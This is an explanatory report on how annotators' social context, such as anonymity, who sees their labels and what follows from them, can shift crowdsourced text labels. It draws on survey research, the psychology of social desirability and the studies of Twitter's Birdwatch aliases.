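# How Annotators' Social Context Changes Crowdsourced Text Labels

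## What an annotator's social context is, and why datasets rarely record it

Software that sorts text, such as a filter for abusive comments, learns from examples that people called annotators have already labeled. Annotators read each text and choose a label from a fixed list, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Many work through crowdsourcing platforms for a small fee per task; others are employees, students or volunteers. Developers use the labels to train a model and then to test it, so a slant in the labels affects both what the model learns and how well it appears to perform.

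Annotators work under social conditions even when they are alone at home. A colleague may read their answers, and a client may refuse to pay for them. Such conditions can change the labels people report for the same texts and instructions. Few researchers have tested this on text labelling itself, and much of the reason to expect it comes from surveys, psychology and related kinds of crowd work.

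### From a text to a reference label

A requester is the person or organisation that commissions labels, decides whether to accept them and sets the pay. The requester also chooses the texts and the possible labels, and writes the instructions. Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021), in *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, treat the rest of the process as a form of content analysis, the social scientists' method for turning text into categories. Annotators train on the labelling scheme, which the requester sometimes revises as a result. They then label at least some of the same items independently, so the requester can calculate how far they agree. Finally, the labels are reconciled by majority vote or by a discussion that ends in one agreed label.

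Crowdsourced datasets commonly settle labels by majority vote. Requesters collect several judgements of each item, merge them and release the result as a single "ground truth", as Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021) describe in *Whose Ground Truth?*. Suppose three of five annotators call a post toxic. The label distribution, meaning the share of annotators who gave each label, is 60% toxic and 40% not toxic, but the reference label used to score models is "toxic". A model that answers "not toxic" is marked wrong, although two of the five annotators agreed with it and one changed vote would have made it right.

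### Four questions about the annotator's situation

An annotator's social context consists of who can identify the annotator, who sees the labels, whose answers the annotator sees, and the consequences of giving one label instead of another.

The first question makes sense only with a stated audience. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) describes crowdwork as so anonymous and geographically scattered that workers struggle to organise. But requesters can reject workers' submissions and withhold the fee, so an annotator can be a stranger to every other annotator and still be exposed to the requester's judgment.

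Seeing the labels is separate from knowing who gave them. For example, a team leader may read a spreadsheet of labels with no names in it, or may know everyone on the team but never open the spreadsheet.

It matters whose answers an annotator sees, as a small case shows. For *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), five annotators marked which answers to survey questions would risk other people's disapproval. On three questions, all five agreed on the direction, but two preferred a more moderate option on the scale. After a brief discussion, all five chose the option nearest the end of the scale. The two may have heard a good argument or may have just wanted to settle the matter, but the final labels would look the same either way.

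The fourth question covers formal consequences, such as a rejected task, and informal ones, such as what a deskmate thinks of you by Friday.

Three other influences on labels are related to social context but distinct from it: demographics (who the annotator is), instructions (what counts as toxic) and layout (how the task looks on screen). All three could stay the same while the audience for the labels changed. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, cite evidence for the effects of demographics and layout: conservative annotators flag anti-Black language less often, and splitting a hate-speech task over two screens raises the share of tweets that annotators flag. The categories sometimes overlap. Being a student is part of an annotator's background, but it is also social context when the student works on a professor's labelling team, and a dataset description that lists "students"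 doesn't show which of the two mattered.

### Two teams, one set of instructions

In a hypothetical example, a requester hires ten people from one pool to label 1,000 forum posts for toxicity and randomly splits them into two teams of five. Every annotator labels every post, and both teams get the same instructions, interface and pay.

In the anonymous team, people work alone and a platform handles the payments. The other annotators, the requester and the public cannot tell who gave a label. The five members of the named team share an office. Once all five have submitted the day's labels, any of them can open the file and see who gave each label.

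One post is a mild joke about an immigrant group. In each team, two of the five annotators privately find it toxic and three do not. The anonymous team reports these views, so the reference label is "not toxic". In the named team, one of the three who found the joke harmless doesn't want to explain that view to colleagues and marks it toxic, which changes the label to "toxic" by three votes to two. In an office that made fun of oversensitive people, annotators could just as easily mark a post they found toxic as "not toxic". These numbers only illustrate how one changed vote can reverse a majority label.

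### Where private judgement and reported label part

Survey researchers have a standard account of what happens between a question and an answer. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divide it into four steps. Applied to the joke, they run as follows:

1. Comprehension: the annotator reads the post and works out what "toxic" is supposed to cover.
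2. Retrieval: relevant things come to mind, such as the definition in the instructions or a similar post from an hour ago.
3. Judgement: the annotator weighs these and arrives at a view.
4. Response: the annotator turns the view into one of the labels on offer.

The fourth step can involve mapping, the search for the option that best fits the view, and editing, in which respondents check an answer against what they said earlier or what other people would approve of. Tourangeau and Rasinski conclude that the final response can be "a compromise" between judgement and social pressure. Tourangeau had made the point more plainly in one of the *Background Papers* by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues, using a survey question about doctor visits. Someone who remembers and dates the visits correctly may still misreport them. People leave things out to avoid embarrassment and make things up to avoid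 disappointing the interviewer.

At this last step, an annotator's reported label can differ from their private judgement. A private judgement is the label an annotator would give if nothing depended on it and nobody could trace it. The reported label is the one they submit. Survey researchers call the difference social desirability bias when it arises because the annotator reports what others will approve of. The person in the named team who flagged the joke understood the post, remembered the instructions and formed a view, but submitted a label that didn't match it.

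Social context can also affect earlier steps in answering. Denton and colleagues, drawing on fieldwork by other researchers, note that annotators tend to regard the requester as better informed, and so resolve unclear cases by guessing how the requester would judge them. An annotator who does this has changed the question at the first step and may then answer the new one sincerely. Months of talk in a shared office could also change what an annotator privately thinks of such jokes, and a promise of anonymity on the day of labelling would not reverse that change.

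The four steps are a useful but rough guide. Tourangeau allowed that people skip steps or take them out of order. Three decades later, in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (2018), he acknowledged that the cognitive approach had neglected motivational and social sources of error, and recommended supplementing it with other models. The steps show where an annotator could edit an answer, but not how often annotators do so.

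### Labelling as a kind of survey

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argue that an account of how people answer surveys also applies well to how they label text. A labelling task superficially resembles a web survey, with a prompt and a set of closed options. Both need accurate answers from a suitable range of people. They place the risk at the same point as Tourangeau and Rasinski do, in the fourth step, where respondents "may edit the true answer" to avoid revealing something sensitive.

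They also list differences, including one that bears directly on social pressure. Surveys mostly ask people about themselves, while labelling tasks mostly ask them to judge something else. Labelling a photo of a bicycle reveals nothing sensitive about the annotator. A toxicity label is an intermediate case, because it is formally a statement about a post, but colleagues who read it can draw conclusions about the person who gave it. It seems reasonable to expect annotators to edit their answers more on such tasks than on factual ones, and probably less than people do on survey questions about drug use or income. This is an inference from surveys that labelling data would have to confirm. The paper's hypotheses about label quality cover wording, multiple labels, item order, "don't know" options, suggested labels and examples, but not who can identify the annotator.

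*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers, applies the full list of survey errors to labelling. On the measurement side, "is the answer correct?" becomes "is the label correct?", and "does the question measure the construct?" becomes "does the label reflect the concept?". On the representation side, "who responds?" becomes "who labels?". Gaps in the list of possible respondents become missing annotators or texts, and sampling becomes the choice of which annotators to employ and which texts to label. Because the two invented teams were formed at random and labelled the same posts, any systematic difference between them belongs on the measurement side. The course lists social desirability first among the known problems of survey answers and says that annotation can be even more susceptible to such problems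 because the work is repetitive. However, the experiments on human annotators that it cites in support concern task design, item order and suggested labels, not social desirability.

The catalogue translates interviewer effects, the errors that arise because of who is asking, into annotator effects. This is sensible if the text is what one wants to measure and the annotator is the instrument. But in the four-step account the annotator is also the respondent, who may be answering with somebody else in mind. The interviewer's closest counterpart in labelling is the requester or the team leader, and the catalogue has no entry for the effects of either.

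The same gap appears in a more formal treatment. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, model the label that annotator $i$ gives to text $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt}).$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the shared reading of the text and $\delta_{ij}$ is the annotator's own stable departure from it. Together they represent the label the annotator believes is right. The other terms describe how reliably the annotator reports that belief: $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the text, $\rho_i$ is the annotator's general tendencies, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is passing circumstances such as fatigue. The model thus separates the annotator's private judgement from the reported label.

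It has no term, however, for a shift that a whole team shares. Suppose that working under their own names pushes all five members of the named team towards "toxic" by the same amount $c$. The shared reading of every post then appears to be $\mu_j + c$, and no analysis of that team alone can separate $\mu_j$ from $c$. If some members feel the pressure more than others, the difference ends up in $\rho_i$ and looks like temperament. High agreement does not rule out a shared shift, since people who all lean the same way may agree more than before. Chew and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They did not model instructions or environment, and they warn that the variance they assign to annotators may mix several mechanisms.

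### What a dataset description contains

Only a comparison with a team in a different situation would reveal the shift, and that requires a written record of the situation. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text. They used a language model to extract 26 categories of information from each paper, after checking that it matched expert readings about as well as the experts matched each other. The table lists the facts about the two invented teams next to some of the audit's reporting rates.

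| Fact about the labelling | Anonymous team | Named team | Share of audited tasks that report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the annotators were recruited | one paid pool | same | 90.4% |
| Number of items | 1,000 posts | same | 86.0% |
| Full guidelines | toxicity instructions | same | 34.1% |
| Who can link a label to a person | nobody | colleagues | no category |
| Who sees individual labels | requester, without names | colleagues, with names | no category |
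| Whose answers the annotator sees | nobody's | colleagues', after submitting | only discussion to settle disagreements |
| What follows from a label | the fee | the fee and colleagues' opinion | only pay |

Every row that authors commonly fill in is identical for the two teams. A reader who saw both descriptions would conclude that the datasets were interchangeable and would attribute any difference between them to chance or to the particular people involved.

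The percentages probably overstate how well papers document annotation, because the audit selected papers whose titles or abstracts mention it. Its authors caution that the wider literature may do worse. They also point out that researchers may have followed a practice without reporting it. Papers on subjective matters such as hate speech, where it would be most useful to know who was watching the annotators, were not systematically better documented than the rest.

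Reporting on annotators was once poor but has improved. An earlier audit, which Geiger and colleagues summarise, covered papers that trained classifiers on Twitter posts. Of those with a new human-labelled dataset, about 75% gave some information about who the labellers were, 55% gave the number of labellers, and none reported what crowdworkers were paid.

Some papers describe their annotators carefully. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports that five annotators, one from each of five groups, labelled each of its 1,021 dialogues. It also names the labelling tool and describes the training session, which used no sample texts so as not to steer anyone's judgement. The paper whose five annotators settled on the end of the scale gives more social detail. It discloses that three of them were authors who knew the study's aims, that the other two had no involvement in the study, and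 that a discussion preceded the uniform labels. These details take only a few sentences, so length can hardly be why other papers omit them.

Habit is a more likely reason. Díaz and colleagues trace crowdwork back to factory piecework and argue that platforms present workers as interchangeable parts. A requester who thinks of annotators that way has little reason to note who was watching them work. The situation is also usually the same for everyone on a project, so nothing in the data draws attention to it. Even research on documentation can leave out the effects of social context. The twelve annotators who built the reference set for Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit were two professors, two postdoctoral researchers, six doctoral students and two master's students. They labelled each task independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus, with a third annotator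 stepping in when they could not. The paper gives everyone's rank, but none of its 26 categories covers whether rank made any difference.

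## What surveys and psychology show about anonymity and honest answers

Anonymity has two opposing effects on people's answers. People who can't be identified risk less by giving an unpopular answer, so they have less reason to hide it. They also have less reason to be careful, because nobody can question them later about a sloppy answer. Survey researchers and psychologists have studied both effects for decades, but hardly ever with people who label text.

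Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Social Desirability Atlas* that social desirability bias pulls answers away from the truth and toward what respondents believe people in their group think one should answer. Respondents weigh the downside of breaking this perceived norm against the discomfort of misreporting. Because the perceived norm depends on the group, the same person might adjust an answer in one direction for colleagues and in the opposite direction for relatives.

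The review separates three motives for misreporting: fear of material consequences such as a fine, worry about other people's opinions, and the wish to keep a good opinion of oneself. An annotator could have all three. Someone who marks a joke about immigrants "not toxic" might lose the fee if the requester disagrees, lose a colleague's respect, or find it harder to see themselves as a person who takes racism seriously. Keeping answers anonymous to colleagues addresses only the worry about colleagues' opinions, and no promise of anonymity can protect annotators' self-image, because they know what they answered.

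### Answers given aloud, on paper and on screen

Most of the evidence on candour comes from comparing ways of asking the same question. In *Sensitive questions in surveys* (2007), Tourangeau and Yan review this research and conclude that misreporting on sensitive topics is common and depends largely on whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report and on how the survey is designed. Across seven studies, they found that reports of illicit drug use rose by a median factor of 1.3 when people filled in the questionnaire themselves instead of answering an interviewer. If 10% of a group admit drug use to an interviewer, that factor implies that 13% would admit it on a form.

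A Norwegian experiment that Bursztyn and colleagues describe shows the direction of such errors. After the 2019 local elections, Kleven and Bergseteren randomly assigned people to a phone or web interview and asked whether they had voted. The rate of false claims to have voted was 4.2% by phone and 2.8% on the web, while the rate of false claims *not* to have voted was 0.3% in both. If people on the phone had simply been more forgetful, both rates should have been higher by phone.

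Removing the interviewer thus seems to help. Replacing paper with a computer helps less, and only for some questions. *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) pooled 460 comparisons from 48 samples, with about 125,000 participants, on questions about drugs, sex, crime and being a victim of abuse. People admitted to such things about 1.19 times as often on a computer as on paper, so a rate of 10% on paper would be roughly 12% on a computer. In the American samples, the difference was larger for more sensitive behaviour. It was also larger for people who answered alone (a predicted ratio of 1.61) than for people tested in groups (1.18), perhaps because neighbours can read each other's screens.

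Answering on a computer seems to make people more willing to admit to particular acts, but it doesn't make them describe their character more modestly. Gnambs and Kaspar's later meta-analysis, *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, covered measures of personality and psychopathology, along with scales that detect people who present themselves too favourably. The overall difference between computer and paper was 0.01, practically nothing. *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys*, a meta-analysis by Dodou and de Winter (2014), reached the same conclusion.

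None of these paper-and-screen comparisons isolates anonymity. Gnambs and Kaspar excluded every study that made respondents identifiable, so the people in their 2014 analysis were anonymous both on paper and on screen. They suggest that privacy may explain the difference instead, because respondents may think other people are less likely to see an answer on a computer, even if neither version carries their name. Annotation has the same distinction between who can identify an annotator and who sees the labels.

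Joinson (1999), in *Social desirability, anonymity, and Internet-based questionnaires*, varied anonymity separately from the medium. Participants answered on the web or on paper, and either anonymously or not. The anonymous participants scored lower on social desirability and social anxiety and higher on self-esteem. Joinson also found less social desirability on the web than on paper. The later meta-analyses do not support that finding, but they do not affect the result for anonymity. However, in an experiment by Barmettler and colleagues that Bursztyn and colleagues report, hiding participants' identities from the experimenter did not significantly change how they behaved in games about sharing money and trusting others.

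Where researchers have been able to check, the additional admissions have mostly been true, although people could in principle also admit to things they never did. Gnambs and Kaspar cite a comparison with university records in which students concealed bad grades less often in a web survey than by telephone. People still conceal a good deal when they are anonymous. Gnambs and Kaspar also report that anonymous surveys can underestimate smoking rates by up to 9 percentage points compared with biological tests.

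### Accountability and care

Lelkes and colleagues (2012) ran three studies to test whether complete anonymity could make students' answers less accurate. Anonymity sometimes led students to report more undesirable attributes, but it consistently made their reports less accurate. Gnambs and Kaspar cite this work as a reason to doubt that anonymity explains the advantage of computers, since respondents who are harder to trace are also harder to hold accountable.

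This result may be consistent with the university records. The web respondents had no interviewer listening, but researchers could link their answers to their records, which generally requires knowing who gave each answer. In the studies by Lelkes and colleagues, nobody could link the students to their answers. People may therefore answer best when those whose opinion they fear cannot see their answers, but someone who cares about accuracy can still trace the answers to them. The two sets of studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

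Survey researchers use the term satisficing for a form of carelessness in which a respondent settles for the first acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. Eckman and colleagues describe people who pick the same position on the scale for every question, or who say yes whatever the question is. They expect similar shortcuts in labelling, where an annotator may judge hundreds of similar items in a row. Careless annotators add systematic errors as well as random noise. If most posts are harmless, clicking "not toxic" without reading is quick and usually right, and the errors all fall on the toxic posts.

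Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the experiments on accountability in 1999 and found that it encourages more thorough thinking only under particular conditions. People think hardest if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience cares about accuracy and about how people reach their judgements. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards its view, which takes less thought, while those who learn of the audience only after committing themselves tend to defend what they have already said.

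These conditions matter for the named team in the invented example, whose members can look up one another's labels. On the first day, nobody knows what the others think of a joke about immigrants, so the prospect of being asked about a label could make everyone read more closely. After a month of eating lunch together, they all know, and under the same rules they might start choosing labels their colleagues would agree with instead of reading carefully.

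Attempts to make respondents more careful can also make them less candid. Clifford and Jerit (2015), in *Do Attempts to Improve Respondent Attention Increase Social Desirability Bias?*, randomly assigned people in an online survey to different warnings meant to make them pay attention. Three of the four warnings improved engagement, but there was also some evidence that warned respondents gave more socially desirable answers. Telling annotators that somebody will review their work may have similar effects, though the experiment concerned survey answers and the evidence for reduced candour was weaker than the evidence for improved engagement.

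### The list experiment

Survey answers can differ depending on how people are asked. To estimate how many people hold a view they may not want to admit, researchers can use a list experiment, also called the item count technique. Respondents see a list of statements and report only how many apply to them, not which ones.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many crowd workers do their tasks for the money. One hundred workers get a short list of three unrelated statements: they drink tea, they own a bicycle, they have lived in more than one town. Another hundred, chosen at random, get the same list plus "I do these tasks for the money". The short list yields an average count of 1.5 and the long list 2.1. Because chance decided who got which list, the additional statement must account for the difference:

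$$\hat{p} = \bar{y}_{\text{long}} - \bar{y}_{\text{short}} = 2.1 - 1.5 = 0.6$$

An estimated 60% of workers are there for the money. If 80% of a third random group say yes when asked directly, the estimated over-reporting is 20 percentage points. A worker who reports a count of two on the long list doesn't reveal which items they agreed with, but one who reports four has agreed with every item and loses that protection.

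This protection makes the estimate less precise. If individual counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the list estimate in the example has a standard error of 14 percentage points, compared with 4 for the direct question. The 20-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the researcher would need nearly 900 people in each group to reduce the gap's standard error to 5 points. The method also assumes that the additional statement doesn't change how people answer the others, and that they count honestly.

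In *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports*, Holbrook and Krosnick used the list technique in a national telephone survey in the United States. It gave a significantly lower turnout estimate than a direct question, which fits the idea that some non-voters are embarrassed to admit they didn't vote. However, a lower estimate is better only if it is closer to the truth. Bursztyn and colleagues found just two studies that checked list experiments against the facts about each respondent, and the direct question was more accurate in both. Among Ugandan firms asked about tax evasion, the list produced a false positive rate of about 18%, against 5% for direct questions, and the researchers attributed this to the complexity of the task. In the other study, on voting, people seem to have entered a plausible number without really counting. Other indirect methods, such as randomised response,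 in which a private coin toss decides whether a person answers truthfully, can confuse people in similar ways.

### What crowd workers say about their motives

Antin and Shaw (2012) used the list experiment to test whether workers in the United States and India were honest about why they worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. They compared list estimates with direct answers about money, fun, killing time and a sense of purpose. American workers over-reported all four motives when asked directly, money most of all. Indian workers over-reported a sense of purpose but under-reported fun and killing time.

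The Indian pattern looks like social desirability, since workers over-report respectable motives and under-report frivolous ones. The American pattern is harder to interpret. If people over-report both killing time and purpose as motives, they may just tend to agree with whatever they are asked, a well-known problem in surveys. Given the two validation studies, some of the gap in either country could also come from workers who miscounted. The study does support the conclusion that the same direct question, on the same platform, can produce errors in different directions in different countries, so a requester who recruits in both could not remove them with a single correction.

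Antin and Shaw asked workers about themselves. The workers had no texts to label and no audience of peers, so the study doesn't show whether scrutiny makes labels worse. Later citations may suggest that it shows more about labels than it does. For example, Draws, Rieger and colleagues cite it in a checklist of biases for requesters, published in the *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021). They explain social desirability as a tendency of crowd workers to make incorrect decisions because other people may examine them.

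It is also uncertain how anonymous such workers feel. They deal with requesters under an anonymous-looking ID of letters and numbers. In 2013, Lease and colleagues showed that this ID could reveal personally identifying information, as Bursztyn and colleagues note. Workers who know this have reason to think that the requester, at least, could identify them even in an anonymous task.

### Anonymous people still follow norms

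An older psychological theory held that people who disappear into a crowd lose their sense of self and stop following social norms. In the 1990s, Reicher, Spears and Postmes proposed a different account, the social identity model of deindividuation effects. They argued that anonymity can hide the differences between a group's members. If the members think of themselves as a group, they then see each other as interchangeable and follow the group's norms more closely. Those norms may be stricter or looser than society's. For example, 4chan and Reddit both let people post without showing who they are, but behaviour that is routine on a 4chan board can get a user banned from a well-moderated Reddit community.

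The model predicts that anonymity will increase conformity only where people have a group in mind. Five strangers who label posts alone for a fee have little to identify with, so the model gives no particular reason to expect anonymity to make them conform. Volunteers who moderate a forum under pseudonyms, however, may share a firm idea of what their community tolerates, and removing even the pseudonyms from their labels could bring the labels closer to that idea. Unlike participants in social psychology's conformity experiments, they would not need to see anyone else's answers. Experiments on group behaviour make this prediction plausible for labelling, and it contradicts the assumption that an anonymous label is always more personal.

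### When a label reveals something about the annotator

The evidence on honest answers applies to labelling only to the extent that a label, which describes a text, also reveals something about the annotator. One way to judge this is to ask whether people with different views would label the text differently. If they would, a colleague who sees the label can infer something about the annotator's views.

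Suppose that 80% of people hostile to immigrants, and 50% of everyone else, would label the earlier mild joke about immigrants "not toxic" (these numbers are invented). A colleague who initially sees a 20% chance that an annotator is hostile should raise that to only about 29% after seeing one "not toxic" label. If the annotator gave ten similar jokes the same label, the figure would rise to about 96%, assuming that each label counts as independent evidence. Real labels aren't fully independent, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, a file with a thousand labels and a name beside each could reveal much more than any survey question about immigration that the annotator would hesitate to answer.

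Colleagues can draw conclusions about an annotator from the labels they give. Hate speech is the obvious case, but the same is true of many political and religious tasks, such as deciding whether an article is biased against a party or whether a cartoon insults a faith. Bursztyn and colleagues mention evidence of social desirability bias in surveys of racial and xenophobic attitudes, the closest survey topic to hate-speech labels, but there were no individual records to check those answers against. The ratios of 1.19 and 1.3 from questions about drugs and sex should not be applied to labels of this kind, because they measure how readily people admit to things they have done, and labeling a joke harmless is not an admission of that sort.

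Part-of-speech tags, which mark each word as a noun, a verb and so on, reveal almost nothing about the annotator's opinions, because whether "running" is a noun in a given sentence has nothing to do with anyone's politics. They can still show that the annotator doesn't know the grammar or wasn't paying attention. For this kind of work, letting a fair-minded reviewer see who gave each tag should reduce candour very little and may well improve care. With hate speech labels, the same arrangement could both reduce candour and improve care, and the survey literature doesn't show which effect would be larger.

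Survey researchers can also check some answers against records, such as a register of who voted. Researchers who study labels have no such record of whether an annotator privately found a joke toxic. If a named team flags more posts than an anonymous one, the named annotators may be hiding their views or the anonymous ones may be skimming, and researchers can't tell which from the flagging rates alone.

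## What happens when crowd raters become anonymous to peers and the public

No published study of text labelling appears to have randomly assigned real annotators to an anonymous or a named team, as in the invented toxicity example, while keeping everything else the same. Research on annotators' identity usually doesn't test the effect of anonymity. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), for example, examines how group membership affects toxicity labels by comparing groups of raters, including African American and LGBTQ raters recruited for the study.

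The closest evidence comes from volunteers who fact-check tweets, students who comment on each other's ideas, and scientists who review papers. They all judge other people's writing, as annotators do, but unlike most annotators, they mainly answer in sentences, and many of them choose what to judge.

### Birdwatch replaces usernames with aliases

In January 2021, Twitter (now X) began a pilot of Birdwatch, a fact-checking programme that it later renamed Community Notes. Its contributors were ordinary users who marked tweets as misleading or not, wrote notes to explain why, and rated the quality of other contributors' notes (MIT Sloan, *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation*, 2022). The first and last of these tasks are effectively labelling. Contributors worked under their Twitter usernames, so anyone who disliked a note could see who wrote it.

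That ended on 22 November 2021, when Twitter introduced aliases, automatically generated display names with no public link to a contributor's account. Popular Science's *Twitter's fledgling misinformation tool is adding aliases* reported that contributors had one chance to pick from five random options. The alias covered both ratings and notes, and replaced the username on everything a contributor had already written. Twitter's guide for contributors, *Aliases*, warned that a reader who remembered who wrote an old note could work out the author's new alias. Contributors worried about this could ask Twitter to delete their past contributions.

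Twitter wanted aliases to make contributors feel comfortable. It also expected readers to focus on a note's content instead of its author, and contributors to find it easier to criticise their own political side without fear of "peer pressure or retribution". Contributors in the pilot had also asked for the change. According to The Verge's *Twitter introduces aliases for contributors to its Birdwatch moderation program* (2021), Twitter said that they "overwhelmingly" preferred aliases, and that the preference was strongest among women and Black contributors.

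These preferences suggest who felt exposed, and that aliases could affect some groups' notes more than others', though they don't show that anyone's notes would change. If usernames had discouraged some groups more than others from assessing certain tweets, aliases would change whose judgements the data includes as well as what each person reports.

The aliases hid contributors from their peers and the public, but not from Twitter, which ran the accounts behind them. Each alias kept a contributor's work under one name, so it could earn a reputation, and a contributor could not escape a poor record by writing another note. Meta runs a similar programme on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its rules in *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, leave author names off notes altogether, although Meta may later add profiles and display names.

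### Measuring a jump at a date

Twitter switched everyone over on the same day, which left no group of contributors under usernames for comparison. Two research teams therefore used a regression discontinuity design, a method for situations in which a rule changes at a threshold. The researcher fits one trend to the data before the threshold and another to the data after it, then measures the gap between them at the threshold itself. With time $t$ and a threshold date $c$, the estimated effect is

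$$\tau = \lim_{t \downarrow c} E[Y_t] - \lim_{t \uparrow c} E[Y_t],$$

where $Y_t$ is the outcome at time $t$, such as the quality of that day's notes. The first term is the level at which the later trend starts, and the second is the level that the earlier trend had reached.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that note scores rise steadily from 50 to 53 out of 100 in the month before the switch, jump to 56 at the switch, and rise steadily to 59 over the following month. The average is 51.5 before and 57.5 after, a difference of 6 points, but part of that difference comes from the improvement already under way. The regression discontinuity estimate excludes this trend by comparing scores immediately before and after the switch, which gives 56 − 53 = 3 points. This estimate is correct only if the earlier trend would have continued smoothly through 22 November had Twitter kept the usernames.

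### Two studies that seem to disagree about quantity

Shan, Wattal and Thatcher (2022), in *How Does Anonymizing Crowdsourced Users' Identity Affect Fact-checking on Social Media Platforms?*, concluded that the aliases led contributors to produce better fact-checks but may not have led them to produce more. A later version, *How Does Anonymizing Users' Identity Affect Fact-checking Contribution on Social Media Platforms?*, states more firmly that quantity did not change. Shan's (2024) dissertation, *Online Misinformation and Fact-Checking*, which includes this research, adds that quality rose significantly more among people who had been fact-checking for longer.

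Borwankar, Zheng and Kannan (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Privacy-Preserving Policies in Crowd-based Misinformation Monitoring Program*, studied the same switch with the same method and found that participants produced content more often and that the content became less negative and more neutral, analytical and authentic.

The findings on quantity differ mostly because the teams counted different things. Borwankar and colleagues found more content but no effect on fact-checking activity, and the latter finding agrees with that of Shan and colleagues. The additional content appears to be participants' other posts on Twitter. McGill Delve's *Should users be moderators?*, an article based on an interview with Borwankar, describes the research as a study of the tone and quality of participants' posts. It also reports that participants had avoided controversial topics under their usernames,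 partly for fear of retaliation, and took up more of them under aliases.

The same team's earlier study suggests why posting might have increased. Zheng reports in *Democratization of Misinformation Monitoring* that when Birdwatch began, users created fewer and shorter tweets and reshared less. If being publicly known as a fact-checker had made people cautious about everything they posted, removing their usernames from the fact-checks could have restored some of the lost activity. A dataset of labels wouldn't show this effect of anonymity because it would occur outside the labelling task.

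The two teams also mean different things by "quality". Borwankar and colleagues use it for a set of properties of the wording, and a calm, analytical post can still be wrong. Shan and colleagues assess the fact-checks, and they present their multi-method work as a way to understand why contributors rate the truth of posts more or less reliably. Both teams' conclusions give the direction of the change but not its size, so they can't be used to predict how much anonymity would change a set of labels.

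An outside standard would help separate accuracy from tone. According to MIT Sloan, Allen, Martel and Rand asked professional fact-checkers to evaluate 57 tweets that Birdwatch contributors had flagged as misleading. At least one fact-checker agreed with the contributors on 86% of the tweets. Comparing that agreement rate before and after Birdwatch introduced aliases would come closer to testing label quality than any measure of neutral language.

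The multi-method study also includes online experiments on why anonymity might matter. They point to people's sense that others are present, the risk of retaliation, confidence in one's own ability to check facts, and a feeling of responsibility for doing so. The dissertation's summary lists all of these except retaliation, which is the explanation closest to the idea that people hide unpopular judgements. The experiments explain people's intentions to fact-check, but on Twitter the amount of fact-checking stayed the same while its quality rose. The experiments therefore leave the rise in quality largely unexplained.

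### What else changed on 22 November

Twitter introduced aliases on the same day as public profile pages that listed each contributor's past notes with their current ratings, according to Engadget's *Twitter adds aliases to protect contributors to its Birdwatch fact check program* (2021). The company added the profiles so that anonymity would not reduce accountability. Whatever effect anonymity has, a visible record gives people a reason to be careful, so a rise in quality could come from the aliases, the profiles, or the combination. A study that measures only the overall change on that day can't separate these effects.

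The switch to aliases also affected raters. Allen, Martel and Rand found that before the switch, Democrats rated 83.1% of fellow Democrats' notes as helpful and 43.3% of Republicans' notes. Republicans rated 87.1% of fellow Republicans' notes as helpful and 25.9% of Democrats' notes. Some of this gap must reflect what the notes said, since people on opposite sides checked different tweets and made different arguments. But some of it may have come from seeing who wrote them.

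If a researcher measures a note's quality by its ratings, hiding the author's name can change the measurement even though the note stays the same. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rated a note by a Democrat, 54.5% of them would find it helpful at the rates above. If hiding the author's name raised Republicans' approval to 36% and lowered Democrats' to 79%, the average would be 57.5%, an increase of three percentage points.

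A requester would be more interested in how anonymity affects the ratings than in how it affects the notes, because a rating of "helpful" or "not helpful" is more like a toxicity label than a written explanation is. Neither team lists a change in how contributors rated one another's notes among its main findings. The aliases would also be a poor test of such a change, because they hid the raters and the note writers at the same time. A Republican who began to approve of more Democratic notes might have stopped worrying about what other Republicans would think, or might not have known that a Democrat wrote them.

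The date of the switch is another weakness. Thanksgiving fell on the Thursday of that week, and the World Health Organization named the Omicron variant of the coronavirus the day after, so people had different amounts of free time and different rumours to check than before the switch. Twitter's announcement of the switch also brought Birdwatch press coverage, which could have attracted new contributors. Researchers can look for similar jumps on dates when Twitter changed nothing, and can compare the same people before and after. Neither check rules out the effect of an event that coincides with the switch and affects everyone.

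A comparison group that stays anonymous makes it easier to separate the effect of losing anonymity from that of other events. In 2014, journalists obtained information that let them identify members of the Swedish discussion forum Flashback who had registered before March 2007, but not those who registered later. *The Effect of Anonymity in Social Media on Fake News Sharing* (Jansson and von Essen, 2026) used 1.98 million posts to compare how the two groups' behaviour changed. News events and holidays affected both groups, so their effects largely cancel out. The exposed members reduced their references to fake-news sites by about a quarter of the average rate.

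People on Flashback shared less dubious material when they lost their anonymity, while people on Birdwatch wrote better fact-checks when they gained it. Both results can be right because the two groups faced different risks. Flashback members faced exposure over things they might be ashamed of, while Birdwatch contributors faced retaliation for work the programme wanted them to do. The effect of being identifiable seems to depend on what the audience would punish, which for a label could be carelessness, an unpopular view, or both.

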